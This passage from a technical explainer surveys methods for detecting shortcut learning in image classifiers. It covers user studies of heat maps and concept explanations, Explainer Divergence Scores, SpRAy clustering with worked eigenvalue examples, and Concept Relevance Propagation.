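Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to assess dog-breed models. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and did not tell the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training pictures or only the model's predictions, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

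| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who knew about the possible signals and saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious model. The explanations may also have had some effect on participants who had not been told about the signals. Those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious model 3, compared with 4 for those who saw no explanations, and Adebayo and colleagues mark these results as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so it is not a clear warning about the model.

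People may also recommend a model despite noticing its shortcut. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) report in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* that participants in their pilot studies considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some of the people who gave a 3 or 4 may have noticed the signal and not minded it.

### Information that a reader can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that Adebayo and colleagues' measures are hard to interpret and can't be compared between kinds of explanation. When they calculated the measures for made-up heat maps, pure noise scored 0.996 for both cause for concern and false alarm, and ideal maps scored 0.991 and 0.990. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, had found a similarity of less than 0.001 between two random pictures. The similarity index probably depends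 heavily on details such as how the maps are scaled, so a threshold like 0.75 may not carry over from one experiment to another.

Their alternative is to train a second classifier to predict from one explanation whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models from different starting weights. They trained the classifier on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations of the other 30 of each kind, using new pictures. The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and random guessing would score 0.5. On the made-up maps, noise scored 0.51 and ideal maps scored 0.82.

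The experiments used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites (flat) and 3dshapes (three-dimensional). Integrated Gradients produced the heat maps, and the influential-examples method again ranked training pictures. Concept extraction uses the network's activations to predict which concepts from a list are present.

| Dataset and planted signal | Heat maps | Influential examples | Concept extraction |
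|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.831 | 0.881 | 0.707 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.717 | 0.795 | 0.744 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.675 | 0.595 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 0.996 | 0.867 | 0.720 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.987 | 0.703 | 0.569 |

All the scores are above 0.5, so every kind of explanation contained some information about the shortcut. The most surprising results come from pictures outside the aligned class that did not contain the signal. Ideal maps of these pictures are the same for both kinds of model, so the classifier could only guess from them. With real heat maps, it was right 59% to 69% of the time on dSprites and at least 98% of the time on 3dshapes, although Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of a shortcut in the 3dshapes maps.

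A classifier can do this by combining many differences that are too small to see. Suppose reliance on a shortcut shifts the relevance of each pixel by a twentieth of its standard deviation. Someone judging by a single pixel would be right 51% of the time. A classifier that combined 10,000 such pixels would be right 99% of the time if they varied independently. Neighbouring pixels in real maps vary together, so the gain would be smaller, but a map could still contain a clear statistical signal and look normal to a person.

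This finding is compatible with the failure of Adebayo and colleagues' participants, who had to interpret explanations by eye. But it doesn't provide a way to find unknown shortcuts. Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each signal, using explanations from 140 models they knew to be spurious or normal. An auditor who could assemble such a collection would already know the shortcut. A classifier trained on squares might also recognise reliance on stripes, but they do not report testing this. The shapes are also far simpler than X-rays, and some of the difference the classifier detected may be a side effect of training on altered pictures.

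*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* offers a more practical way to use patterns that people can't see. The method compares three models: the audited model, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict a suspected attribute such as the patient's sex. It divides the heat maps into regions, ranks the regions by relevance over the whole test set, and checks whether the audited model's ranking resembles the attribute model's. The auditor doesn't need to know what the attribute looks like in an X-ray, but must suspect it and have labels for it.

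### Methods that the experiment left out

Adebayo and colleagues did not test clustered explanations. Their cause-for-concern measure also assumes that the auditor has only pictures without the spurious signal, and heat maps of those pictures can look normal even when they are accurate. An auditor with the training data would also have pictures that contain the signal, but would need a way to find them.

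They also briefly examined ACE, which discovers concepts without being told what to look for. ACE cuts pictures into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts, so it can find a tag only if the tag becomes its own segment. This happened in 25% of the pictures they tried, and the segmentation was ineffective for stripes and blur. They did not show ACE's concepts to participants in their user study.

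Sixt and colleagues tested automatically discovered concepts on people. They generated pictures of two kinds of imaginary animal, built from blocks, that differ in leg position. They made colour and block shape correlate with the kind of animal, and the model learned to use both. Each participant saw one kind of explanation and judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model. The study began with 240 people, and 192 remained after the researchers excluded those who had misunderstood the task or copied their answers.

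One group saw concepts that an algorithm had extracted from one of the network's layers, each illustrated by five pictures with the relevant region highlighted. A second group saw counterfactuals, versions of a picture altered to raise or lower the model's score. The third saw no explanation, only 50 pictures arranged by the model's score. The percentages of correct answers were:

| What participants saw | All five attributes | Colour (relevant) | Background (irrelevant) |
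|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures arranged by score | 80.8% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Discovered concepts | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

People shown the concepts did worse than the 50% they would have got by guessing. The highlighted region was often the entire animal, so people couldn't tell whether its colour, shape or legs mattered. The result may not apply to better concepts, because the ones in the study correlated only weakly with the model's score (0.21 to 0.34) and represented a single layer. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar effect in another experiment, where people predicted a classifier's decisions less accurately with uninformative explanations than with none.

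The plain grid did well partly because the bias affected many pictures and the researchers had already listed the five attributes. A grid of 50 random pictures would often miss a shortcut as rare as the watermark in the running example.

Casper and colleagues tested methods that generate new images to trigger a particular prediction, and so need no pictures of the shortcut. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) reports that crowdworkers in that benchmark identified the planted feature 49% of the time, well above the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight options. However, an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut has no list of options.

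### Noticing a shortcut is not enough

Recent user studies test whether people recognise a problem that is visible in an explanation. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 participants pictures of people near railway tracks and a simulated AI's decision about whether each situation was dangerous. They explained each decision with five other pictures that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. In half of the trials, all five had the same background as the original, which implied that the AI was using the background. In the other half, the background varied. Participants had first watched a video explaining that examples can be too similar, which raises doubts about whether the AI will work on other pictures.

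Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100 in 128 trials. The average rating was 55.0 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 5 of the 59 participants rated the AI at least 5 points higher when the background varied, while 14 rated it at least 5 points higher when the background stayed the same. For the other 40, the difference was less than 5 points. When the person's distance from the tracks varied, a sign that the AI was ignoring something important, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same.

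Participants were not asked to look for shortcuts, so some may have noticed the repeated background but considered it unimportant. They were also not experts in AI or railway safety. Still, an auditor who reacted the same way would pass over a plainly visible shortcut. An earlier experiment on the same kind of explanation, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), found that people preferred examples that closely matched the original picture and did not distinguish useful generalisations from errors.

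Medical training doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians, predictions from a deliberately biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With heat-map-style explanations added, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

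Other recent studies gave participants easier tasks. *DEXTER* (2025) asked 100 crowdworkers how well generated pictures matched the features a classifier attends to. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science students reviewed a model's concepts and marked the spurious ones, so they knew they were looking for shortcuts.

Explanations of real models may be harder to judge than those in the railway experiment. Müller and Klausing point out that an exactly repeated background is easy to spot, whereas a real model's example pictures might share only sunny weather or a rural setting. The auditor would have to notice the similarity and then realise that it is a reason for concern.

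## Clustering heat maps across a dataset

An auditor who reads heat maps at random spends most of the time on ordinary pictures. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) first sorts all of a class's heat maps into groups, so the auditor can look at a few from each. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced it in the paper where they reported the aeroplane padding. If a model recognises some horses by their bodies and others by a copyright tag, it should produce two kinds of heat map, and similar maps should end up in the same group even if nobody suspects the tag.

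SpRAy compares heat maps rather than the pictures themselves. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the horse pictures directly, the result depended on the colours and layout of the scenes. The tag covers too few pixels to much affect how similar two pictures are, but it can receive most of the relevance in a heat map.

### From heat maps to groups

The procedure handles one class at a time:

1. Compute a heat map for every picture in the class, usually with LRP.
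2. Shrink the maps to the same small size. Lapuschkin and colleagues added up the relevance in each cell of a 20 × 20 grid, which turned each map into a list of 400 numbers. Grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 gave similar results.
3. Link each map to the *k* maps most similar to it. They set *k* to the logarithm of the number of maps, which is about 7 for a class of 1,300. A table *W* records the links: *w*ᵢⱼ is 1 if map *i* is among the nearest neighbours of map *j* or the other way round, and 0 otherwise.
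4. Form the graph Laplacian, *L* = *D* − *W*, where *D* has the number of links of each map on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
5. Compute the eigenvalues of *L* and sort them from smallest to largest. The number of eigenvalues near zero suggests how many groups there are. A sudden jump to larger values, the eigengap, shows where to stop counting.
6. Use the eigenvectors that belong to the small eigenvalues as coordinates for the maps, and run an ordinary clustering algorithm on those coordinates. A person then looks at the groups.

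Delzer and Bender describe one of many variants, in which each link has a weight between 0 and 1, exp(−‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the two maps and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Lapuschkin and colleagues also normalised *L* so that they could compare classes of different sizes. To display the result, most researchers use the algorithms t-SNE or UMAP, which arrange the maps as points in a flat scatter plot, keeping similar ones close together where possible.

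### Six maps in two blocks

Suppose a class has six pictures. Maps 1 to 4 highlight the horse, and maps 5 and 6 highlight a tag. Every map has a link of weight 1 to every other map in its block and no link to the other block. The Laplacian is then:

```
 3  -1  -1  -1   0   0
-1   3  -1  -1   0   0
-1  -1   3  -1   0   0
-1  -1  -1   3   0   0
 0   0   0   0   1  -1
 0   0   0   0  -1   1
```

An eigenvector of *L* is a list *v* of six numbers, one per map, for which *Lv* = λ*v*. The number λ is its eigenvalue. If *v* has length 1, then

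λ = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ(*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ)²,

where the sum covers every pair of maps. Each link adds a penalty if the maps at its two ends have different numbers, so λ is 0 only if linked maps always have the same number.

With two separate blocks, the maps in the first block can all have one number and the maps in the second block another without any penalty. Every list that avoids a penalty is a combination of (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1), so *L* has exactly two eigenvalues of 0, one for each block. If all six maps were linked to each other, only a list with the same number six times would avoid a penalty, and *L* would have only one eigenvalue of 0.

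The two lists also give the coordinates for the last step. Maps 1 to 4 are all at (1, 0) and maps 5 and 6 are both at (0, 1), so any clustering algorithm can separate them.

Real maps are rarely this tidy. The table shows what happens to the eigenvalues when the links change:

| Links | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| Only within the two blocks | 0, 0, 2, 4, 4, 4 |
| Also a link of weight 0.1 between maps 4 and 5 | 0, 0.07, 2.05, 4, 4, 4.08 |
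| Within the blocks, and from maps 5 and 6 to maps 1 and 2 | 0, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6 |
| Between all six maps | 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 |

With the weak link, the second eigenvalue is slightly above 0 but still far below the third. Its eigenvector is roughly proportional to (1, 1, 1, 1, −2, −2), so it still separates the two blocks. Two eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump therefore suggest that the model has two strategies for the class.

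The third row can result from the nearest-neighbour rule itself. If *k* is 3, maps 5 and 6 each have only one possible neighbour in their own block, so each must also link to two horse maps. The second eigenvalue then rises to 2, and no sign of a separate group remains. A group can separate completely only if it has more than *k* members, so with *k* = 7 it needs at least eight. In the running example, the 13 pictures with the watermark would be enough, but if only five of the 1,300 pictures had it, they could at best form a partly separate group.

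### Horses, boats and aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to the two models from the horse comparison on PASCAL VOC. The Fisher vector model's heat maps for horses fell into four groups. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other showjumping surroundings. The remaining two highlighted the copyright tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures. For the neural network, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. This fits the earlier finding that the network did not use the tag.

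They then ranked all 20 classes by their second eigenvalue, since a low value means that a class's heat maps almost split into two groups. For the Fisher vector model, horses came first and boats second, with a noticeable gap before the third class. For the neural network, aeroplanes came third and had unusually large gaps between their first few eigenvalues. The scatter plot contained a small group of pictures with relevance along the top and bottom borders, which led the researchers to the padding.

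They tested this suspicion by changing the padding. The average aeroplane score of the aeroplane pictures fell when they cropped the pictures or padded them with mirrored content, a random colour, sky blue or random noise, and noise lowered it most. In pictures of other things, sky-blue padding raised the aeroplane score. Plain-colour padding had a stronger effect in the roughly 3,800 landscape-format pictures, where it lies at the top and bottom, than in the roughly 900 portrait-format ones, where it lies at the sides. This is good evidence that the network used the padding, although it recognised most aeroplanes by other features too.

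Comparing the models' accuracy would have drawn attention to classes such as birds, dogs and sheep, where the neural network most clearly outperformed the Fisher vector model, rather than to horses, boats and aeroplanes. Both models seemed to find horses more easily in pictures with hurdles, but the neural network's heat maps showed relevance on the horse and the rider's knees. The network probably benefited from the view in these pictures, which often showed a horse from the front in mid-jump.

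### Ranking a thousand classes

A person can compare eigenvalues by eye for PASCAL VOC's 20 classes, but hardly for ImageNet's 1,000. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) therefore scored each class by how well its groups separate. They used Fisher discriminant analysis, which looks for directions along which groups are far apart relative to the spread within each group.

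For a direction *u*, the ratio to maximise is

(*u*ᵀ*S*ᵇ*u*) / (*u*ᵀ*S*ʷ*u*),

where *S*ᵇ measures how far the group centres lie from the overall mean and *S*ʷ how far the maps lie from the centre of their own group. Suppose four maps lie on a line at 0, 2, 8 and 10, and the first two form one group and the last two another. The group centres are 1 and 9, and the overall mean is 5. The spread between groups is 4² + 4² = 32, the spread within groups is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and the ratio is 8. If the second group were at 3 and 5 instead, the ratio would be only 1.1.

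The score for a class, τ, is an average over several clusterings with different numbers of groups, so the auditor doesn't have to decide in advance how many strategies the class contains. The auditor starts with the classes that have the highest τ.

Anders and colleagues applied this to VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The "laptop" class had a very high score because many of its pictures show the same computer from the same angle on a white background, with different patterns on the lid. In the garbage truck class, they found a group of images with the same watermark. In the "stole" class (a kind of shawl), one group showed mannequins, with high relevance on the heads. In the carton class, they found both watermarks mentioned earlier.

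The central carton watermark is encouraging for the running example, because bounding-box scores tend to miss a watermark that overlaps the object. SpRAy needs no boxes, and can separate the watermarked pictures if their heat maps resemble each other more than they resemble those of the other pictures.

To check the ranking, Anders and colleagues judged by hand whether a likely shortcut was present in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, higher scores went with likely shortcuts. In the other two sets, the scores were hardly better than chance at identifying classes with shortcuts, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes had one. The researchers note that shortcuts were sporadic in those sets, which makes the estimate less reliable. They call a high score an excellent indicator, but this seems to hold only near the top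 of the list. The ranking is useful for deciding which classes to inspect first, but a low score does not rule out a shortcut.

Some groups also formed around features that had little influence on the model. Anders and colleagues pasted several of these features onto every validation picture from 100 classes. The pattern of jigsaw pieces from the "jigsaw puzzle" class made accuracy collapse, but the watermark from the garbage trucks and the rounded corners of some stole pictures had little effect. A group of similar maps therefore only suggests a spurious correlation, even when the common feature is plainly visible and unrelated to the label.

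### Coloured digits

Researchers need to know where the shortcuts are to find out which ones SpRAy misses, so Anders and colleagues made ten versions of MNIST, a collection of white-on-black handwritten digits. In each version they coloured 20% of the pictures of one digit, then trained a network on it. They kept the relevances of the red, green and blue values separate because adding them up would have hidden the colour.

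They then coloured every picture in the validation set. If a network had learned that, say, blue means 3, it would now classify many other digits as 3. Accuracy fell below 30% for the networks in which the coloured digit was 0, 3, 6, 7 or 9. For all five, τ was high and the coloured pictures separated clearly from the white ones. The networks for 2 and 4 had barely learned to associate the colour with the digit, and their scores were low.

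The network for 8 often classified coloured digits as 8, but τ was close to zero and the clustering showed no sign of a shortcut. For the digit 1, τ was high although the colour misled the network comparatively little. SpRAy revealed most of the shortcuts in this experiment but missed at least one that clearly affected predictions. The conditions were also favourable, since a fifth of the class had the colour and it was always the same.

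Auditors could instead look for unusual activations, which doesn't require computing relevance. Anders and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, after adding a grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplane pictures. A standard outlier score found the patched pictures no better than guessing. The same score worked perfectly when they put the patch on pictures of other things and labelled them "aeroplane", because those pictures did not look like aeroplanes. The team did not run SpRAy on the same pictures, so the experiment shows a weakness of outlier scores but not that SpRAy would have done better.

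### Shortcuts that change position

SpRAy on pixels compares two heat maps cell by cell. Suppose each map has a total relevance of 1, all in one cell. If it is the same cell in both maps, the distance between them is 0. If the cells differ, the distance is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, whether both contain a ruler or one contains a ruler and the other a mole. Rulers that lie in a different place in every picture therefore do not form a group.

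Shrinking the heat maps makes clustering slightly less sensitive to shifts in position. With a 20 × 20 grid, each cell covers about 11 × 11 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, so a shift of a few pixels often makes no difference. A coarser grid would tolerate larger shifts but would also mix a small tag with whatever is next to it.

The horse tags are a mild example of the problem. Once the maps had the same shape, the tags in portrait and landscape pictures no longer lined up, and the tags formed two groups. This did no harm because so many of the pictures had a tag. If the 13 watermarks in the running example were spread evenly over four positions, each position would have only three or four pictures, too few to form a separate group with *k* = 7.

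Anders and colleagues also ran SpRAy on the relevances of inner layers, which LRP already computes as it works back to the pixels. In a convolutional layer, each channel has its own grid of relevances. If a channel responds to rulers, its relevance appears in the part of the grid that matches the ruler's position in the picture. Summing each grid leaves one number per channel, so pictures with rulers in different places give the clustering algorithm similar inputs. Even without summing, position matters less in deeper layers because their grids are coarser.

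Inner layers can also separate features that overlap in the picture. A colour cast and a tissue pattern, for example, occupy the same pixels but may activate different channels. Delzer and Bender regard this as a main advantage of SpRAy over reading heat maps. But people can't read relevances from deep layers as a picture, so they have to work out what a group has in common from the original photographs and their pixel maps.

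Inner layers do not always work better than pixel maps. When Anders and colleagues compared the layers of VGG-16 for three ImageNet classes, τ was highest for the pixel maps for laptops and mountain bikes, and for an inner layer for swimming trunks. The images in the most distinct mountain bike group had a grey border and a watermark. To find out which groups accounted for the high swimming trunks score, the researchers left out one group at a time and recalculated τ. The two most distinct of the 32 groups contained good pictures of swimming trunks. The third showed men's bare upper bodies. The researchers consider this a shortcut, and an auditor who looked only at the most distinct group would have missed it.

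They suggest that simple artifacts separate best near the input and complex ones in deeper layers. Three classes are weak evidence, but Delzer and Bender later saw a similar pattern. In their experiments, a difference in background brightness was clearer in a middle layer than near the output, while more complex shortcuts usually separated best in one of the last two layers they tried. An auditor who doesn't know what the shortcut is can't use this rule to choose a layer.

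### Picking out groups by eye

In the final step, inspection, the user switches often between scatter plots, photographs and heat maps. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) describes three free programs. Zennit computes the relevances, CoRelAy clusters them, and ViRelAy displays the results in a web browser. ViRelAy's scatter plot shows each photograph as a point, coloured by group. The user can hover over a point to see the photograph, or select several points to view their photographs, their heat maps, or the heat maps laid over the photographs. The screen also shows the eigenvalues and the size of each group.

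To demonstrate the programs, the researchers repeated the PASCAL VOC analysis. They searched the classes' scatter plots for small groups set apart from the rest. The plot for birds was one even cloud, but the plot for horses had several outlying groups. The photographs in each of these groups had a copyright notice, with a different notice for each group. The heat maps confirmed that the model relied on the notices. The researchers already knew about the notices, so the demonstration shows how quickly a user can confirm such a finding, but not how likely a newcomer would be to make it.

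Lapuschkin and colleagues interpret the even cloud for birds as a sign of a coherent and robust strategy, but it is only evidence that the strategy is consistent. If a model recognised every bird by the branch it was sitting on, the heat maps might also form one even cloud. The Fisher vector model had a similar problem with aeroplanes. It relied heavily on plain sky in the upper part of the picture, which was barely noticeable in the eigenvalues, though they could see it in the scatter plot and the maps. Auditors should therefore look at a few maps from the largest group too, however ordinary it seems.

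According to the software paper, one machine is enough to run SpRAy even on ImageNet, so computing is not the main obstacle. This is partly because SpRAy handles each class separately. A class of 1,300 maps has about 845,000 pairs to compare, so 1,000 such classes have about 845 million, while comparing all 1.3 million maps with each other would involve about 845 billion. But when classes are handled separately, a watermark that occurs in many of them forms only a small group in each, and may be too rare in any single class to form a group at all. The watermark at the bottom right of the carton images is an example, since it also occurs in other classes.

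### A test with known groups

Successful examples do not show how often a method fails. Delzer and Bender provide the most detailed independent test of SpRAy so far, although they were mainly comparing ways of repairing models. Many repair methods need group labels, which mark whether each picture contains the spurious feature. Such labels rarely exist, so researchers sometimes use clusters of heat maps instead, as in the 2024 method ExMap. Delzer and Bender tested how accurate labels from SpRAy would be.

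They used five datasets, each with two classes and one known spurious feature:

- **Squares** consists of computer-generated pictures of a small red square at a random position. The class depends on the brightness of the square, and the spurious feature is the brightness of the background.
- **CelebA Smiling** contains the photographs with bold and faint watermarks described earlier, which show celebrities.
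- **CelebA Blond** uses photographs from the same collection, without the watermark, to distinguish blond people from others. The spurious feature is gender.
- **Camelyon17** contains microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer. The spurious feature is the colour cast of the hospital that made the image.
- **Follicles** contains microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. The spurious feature is their size, which naturally goes with the stage.

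They left Follicles unchanged and made two versions of each of the others, for nine datasets in total. The eight new versions each had 1,000 pictures, 500 per class. In the symmetric version, 490 pictures in one class had the feature and 10 in the other did. In the asymmetric version, half the pictures in one class had the feature and 10 in the other did. The rare groups therefore made up 2% of their class.

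Models trained on these pictures relied heavily on shortcuts. On the symmetric Squares, validation accuracy was 97.5%, but accuracy on new pictures from the worst-performing of the four groups was 1.8%.

Delzer and Bender computed relevances in various layers and tried to separate the pictures with the feature from those without it. They obtained labels good enough to use for repair in five of the nine versions. The percentages they report refer to the groups they found. For example, 20% of one group in CelebA Smiling had the right label. Multiplying these percentages by the group sizes gives the number of pictures they found from each rare group:

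| Version | Rare group | Pictures in it | Pictures in the group found | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Dark square, dark background | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, symmetric | Bright square, bright background | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | Bright square, dark background | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | Not smiling, bold watermark | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| Smiling, symmetric | Smiling, faint watermark | 10 | 12 | 7 |
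| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Cancer, rarer hospital | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Follicles | Early stage, large | 125 | 92 | 70 |
| Follicles | Later stage, small | 114 | 145 | 92 |

They obtained no usable gender labels for either version of CelebA Blond or for the asymmetric CelebA Smiling. (In the text, they name the symmetric version of CelebA Smiling as the one that failed, but their tables contain results for that version and none for the asymmetric one.) For the symmetric Camelyon17, they could label only the cancer images.

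Background brightness was the easiest feature to find, although such features are hard to see in individual heat maps. Gender was the hardest. Delzer and Bender attribute this to its complexity, since gender involves hairstyle, make-up, chin shape and other features. The models also relied on gender less, so their heat maps may have contained less evidence of a shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was about 40% for both versions of CelebA Blond, compared with 1% for the asymmetric CelebA Smiling. Weak reliance can't explain every failure, because SpRAy also failed on the asymmetric CelebA Smiling model, which relied very heavily on the watermark.

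### How much manual work the groups took

Delzer and Bender tried four clustering algorithms, and only DBSCAN, which finds dense regions of points, occasionally produced usable labels. They suspect that the others could not handle groups as unequal as 490 and 10 pictures. They therefore drew the groups by hand in ViRelAy, after making many scatter plots with different settings. UMAP separated the groups more sharply than t-SNE, but it tended to split the large group into pieces, which could mislead someone who doesn't know how many groups to expect.

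The appearance of the heat maps was a poor guide to which settings would produce good groups. Easily readable maps did not necessarily lead to good groups on CelebA, and worse-looking maps often did on Squares. Clustering needs maps that are consistent within a group and different between groups, and maps can meet both conditions without making sense to a person.

Delzer and Bender also knew which groups to expect, and they chose layers and settings by looking for those groups. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have found all of them, so an auditor would probably get worse results.

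In another respect, the test was harder than an audit, because repair methods need the right label for every picture, while an auditor only has to notice that a shortcut exists. The group with an accuracy of 20% contained 30 pictures, six of which had a bold watermark. Only ten of the 500 pictures of people who weren't smiling had one, so 30 of them chosen at random would have contained an average of 0.6. Six might well be enough to make an auditor suspicious, particularly if the heat maps highlighted the watermarks.

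Even such imprecise labels were useful for some repairs. One method, P-ClArC, removes the direction of the spurious feature from the network's activations. On the symmetric CelebA Smiling, it raised the average accuracy over the four groups from 51.3% to 64.6% with the labels from SpRAy, and to 65.9% with the true labels. The difference was much larger for another method, RR-ClArC, which reached 57.0% with SpRAy's labels and 68.7% with the true ones. Chance probably affected these figures, because the researchers chose the final models using validation sets with only two pictures from each rare group.

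Delzer and Bender also found features that they had not planned. In Camelyon17, some images from one hospital had a black bar across part of them. In their sample, the bar happened to appear only in images of healthy tissue, and these images formed a more conspicuous group than those with the rarer colour cast. In CelebA Blond, the photographs often grouped by background colour instead of by gender.

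These groups counted as failures in the study because they did not match the feature that Delzer and Bender wanted to label, but they could be the most valuable result of an audit. The black bar had not been planted as a test, and a network that treats it as a sign of healthy tissue could miss a cancer. Delzer and Bender had no labels for the bar or the background colours and did not pursue them, so it is unclear how strongly the models relied on either. An auditor could test the bar's influence by adding it to images of cancerous tissue and checking whether the predictions change.

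## Relevance of concepts, in one prediction and across a class

SpRAy can group pictures that a model treats alike, but a person still has to work out what the pictures in a group have in common. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) helps by producing a separate heat map for each neuron, along with example pictures that show what the neuron responds to. Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX) builds on CRP by finding the combinations of concepts that a model typically uses for a class.

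### One heat map per neuron

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* introduced CRP as an extension of LRP, which passes a score backwards through the network. CRP does the same until it reaches a chosen layer, where it sets the relevance of every neuron except one to zero, then continues down to the pixels. The resulting map shows only the relevance that passed through that neuron.

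If *c* is the chosen neuron, the relevance that neuron *j* in its layer passes to neuron *i* in the layer below is

*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) · δⱼ꜀ · *R*ⱼ,

where δⱼ꜀ is 1 if *j* is the chosen neuron and 0 otherwise. Without δⱼ꜀, this is the ordinary LRP formula. An auditor can also keep several neurons of one layer, which adds their maps together, or one neuron in each of two layers, which leaves only the relevance that passed through both.

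Suppose a picture of a carton consists of three patches in a row, each with the value 1, and has a watermark across the middle. A "cardboard" neuron receives all three patches with weight 2, so its activation is 6. A "lettering" neuron receives only the middle patch, with weight 4, so its activation is 4. The carton score is the sum of the two activations, 10.

| Heat map | Left | Middle | Right | Total |
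|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRP, cardboard neuron | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| CRP, lettering neuron | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Ordinary LRP | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 |

The ordinary map is brightest in the middle but doesn't show why. A network without a lettering neuron would produce the same map if its cardboard neuron received the patches with weights 2, 6 and 2. CRP gives different results for the two networks, because 40% of the score in the first network passes through the lettering neuron.

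The totals can also show that a concept matters more than an ordinary map suggests. In one of the paper's examples, a picture of a dog, a neuron for fur contributed more to the score than a neuron for eyes, although the ordinary map is most intense at the eye. The fur neuron's relevance was spread over much of the picture, while the relevance of the eye neuron and a snout neuron was concentrated on the eye.

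If one neuron responds to both lettering and cardboard edges, its CRP map will still mix the two.

### Choosing reference images by relevance

A concept's heat map still shows only a location, so the auditor also needs reference images to learn what the neuron represents. These are usually the pictures that activate the neuron most strongly. CRP's companion method, Relevance Maximization, instead chooses the pictures in which the neuron is most relevant to the prediction. It scores each picture in the dataset by the neuron's relevance, either summed over its whole grid or taken as the largest single value, and shows the few with the highest scores. The software can also crop each picture and black out the parts that are irrelevant to the neuron.

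Ranking pictures by activation and by relevance can give different orders because a later layer may cancel a strong activation. Suppose the next neuron computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ and outputs 0 if the result is negative. In a picture with *x*₁ = 5 and *x*₂ = 6, the output is 0, so *x*₁ has no relevance. In a picture with *x*₁ = 3 and *x*₂ = 1, the output is 2, and if this is also the score, the relevance of *x*₁ is 3. Ranking by activation places the first picture higher, although *x*₁ contributed nothing to its score.

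The pictures that most activated one neuron of a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet showed thin white lines, such as spider webs and whiskers, and did not suggest a shortcut. But the pictures in which the neuron was most relevant mostly showed written characters, many of them from watermarks.

Ranking pictures by relevance also gave more consistent results than ranking them by activation. For another neuron, both relevance rankings and one of the two activation rankings produced pictures of the sea, while the other activation ranking mostly produced dogs' legs with long fur. But a neuron's top pictures may still show only one of its uses, so the researchers also rank pictures separately for each class. For one neuron, this produced pictures of strawberries, ambulances and hens, which showed that the shared feature was the colour red.

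### Shortcuts that CRP exposed

The watermark discovery began with a picture of a safe. The ordinary heat map highlighted a horizontal band across the centre, where there was a watermark. The researchers added up each neuron's relevance within this band, and the reference images for the top neurons showed that these neurons responded to white strokes in writing. Switching off the 20 most relevant neurons one after another lowered the network's confidence that the picture showed a safe, but the watermark was not decisive.

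Next, they searched for other classes in which one of these neurons was highly relevant. They found similar watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. Some were so faint that a person could easily overlook them. Unlike SpRAy, this search covers all classes at once. It also showed that the network used the same neuron for pumas' whiskers and for spider webs, so removing the neuron could harm legitimate predictions.

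In the running example, such a search could probably find most of the 13 watermarked pictures if the network has a neuron for the watermark. But the auditor would first have to come across one of these pictures or identify the neuron in some other way. Someone who explains randomly chosen predictions with CRP still needs 267 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the watermark. The watermark would be easier to recognise than in an ordinary heat map, even across the centre of the object.

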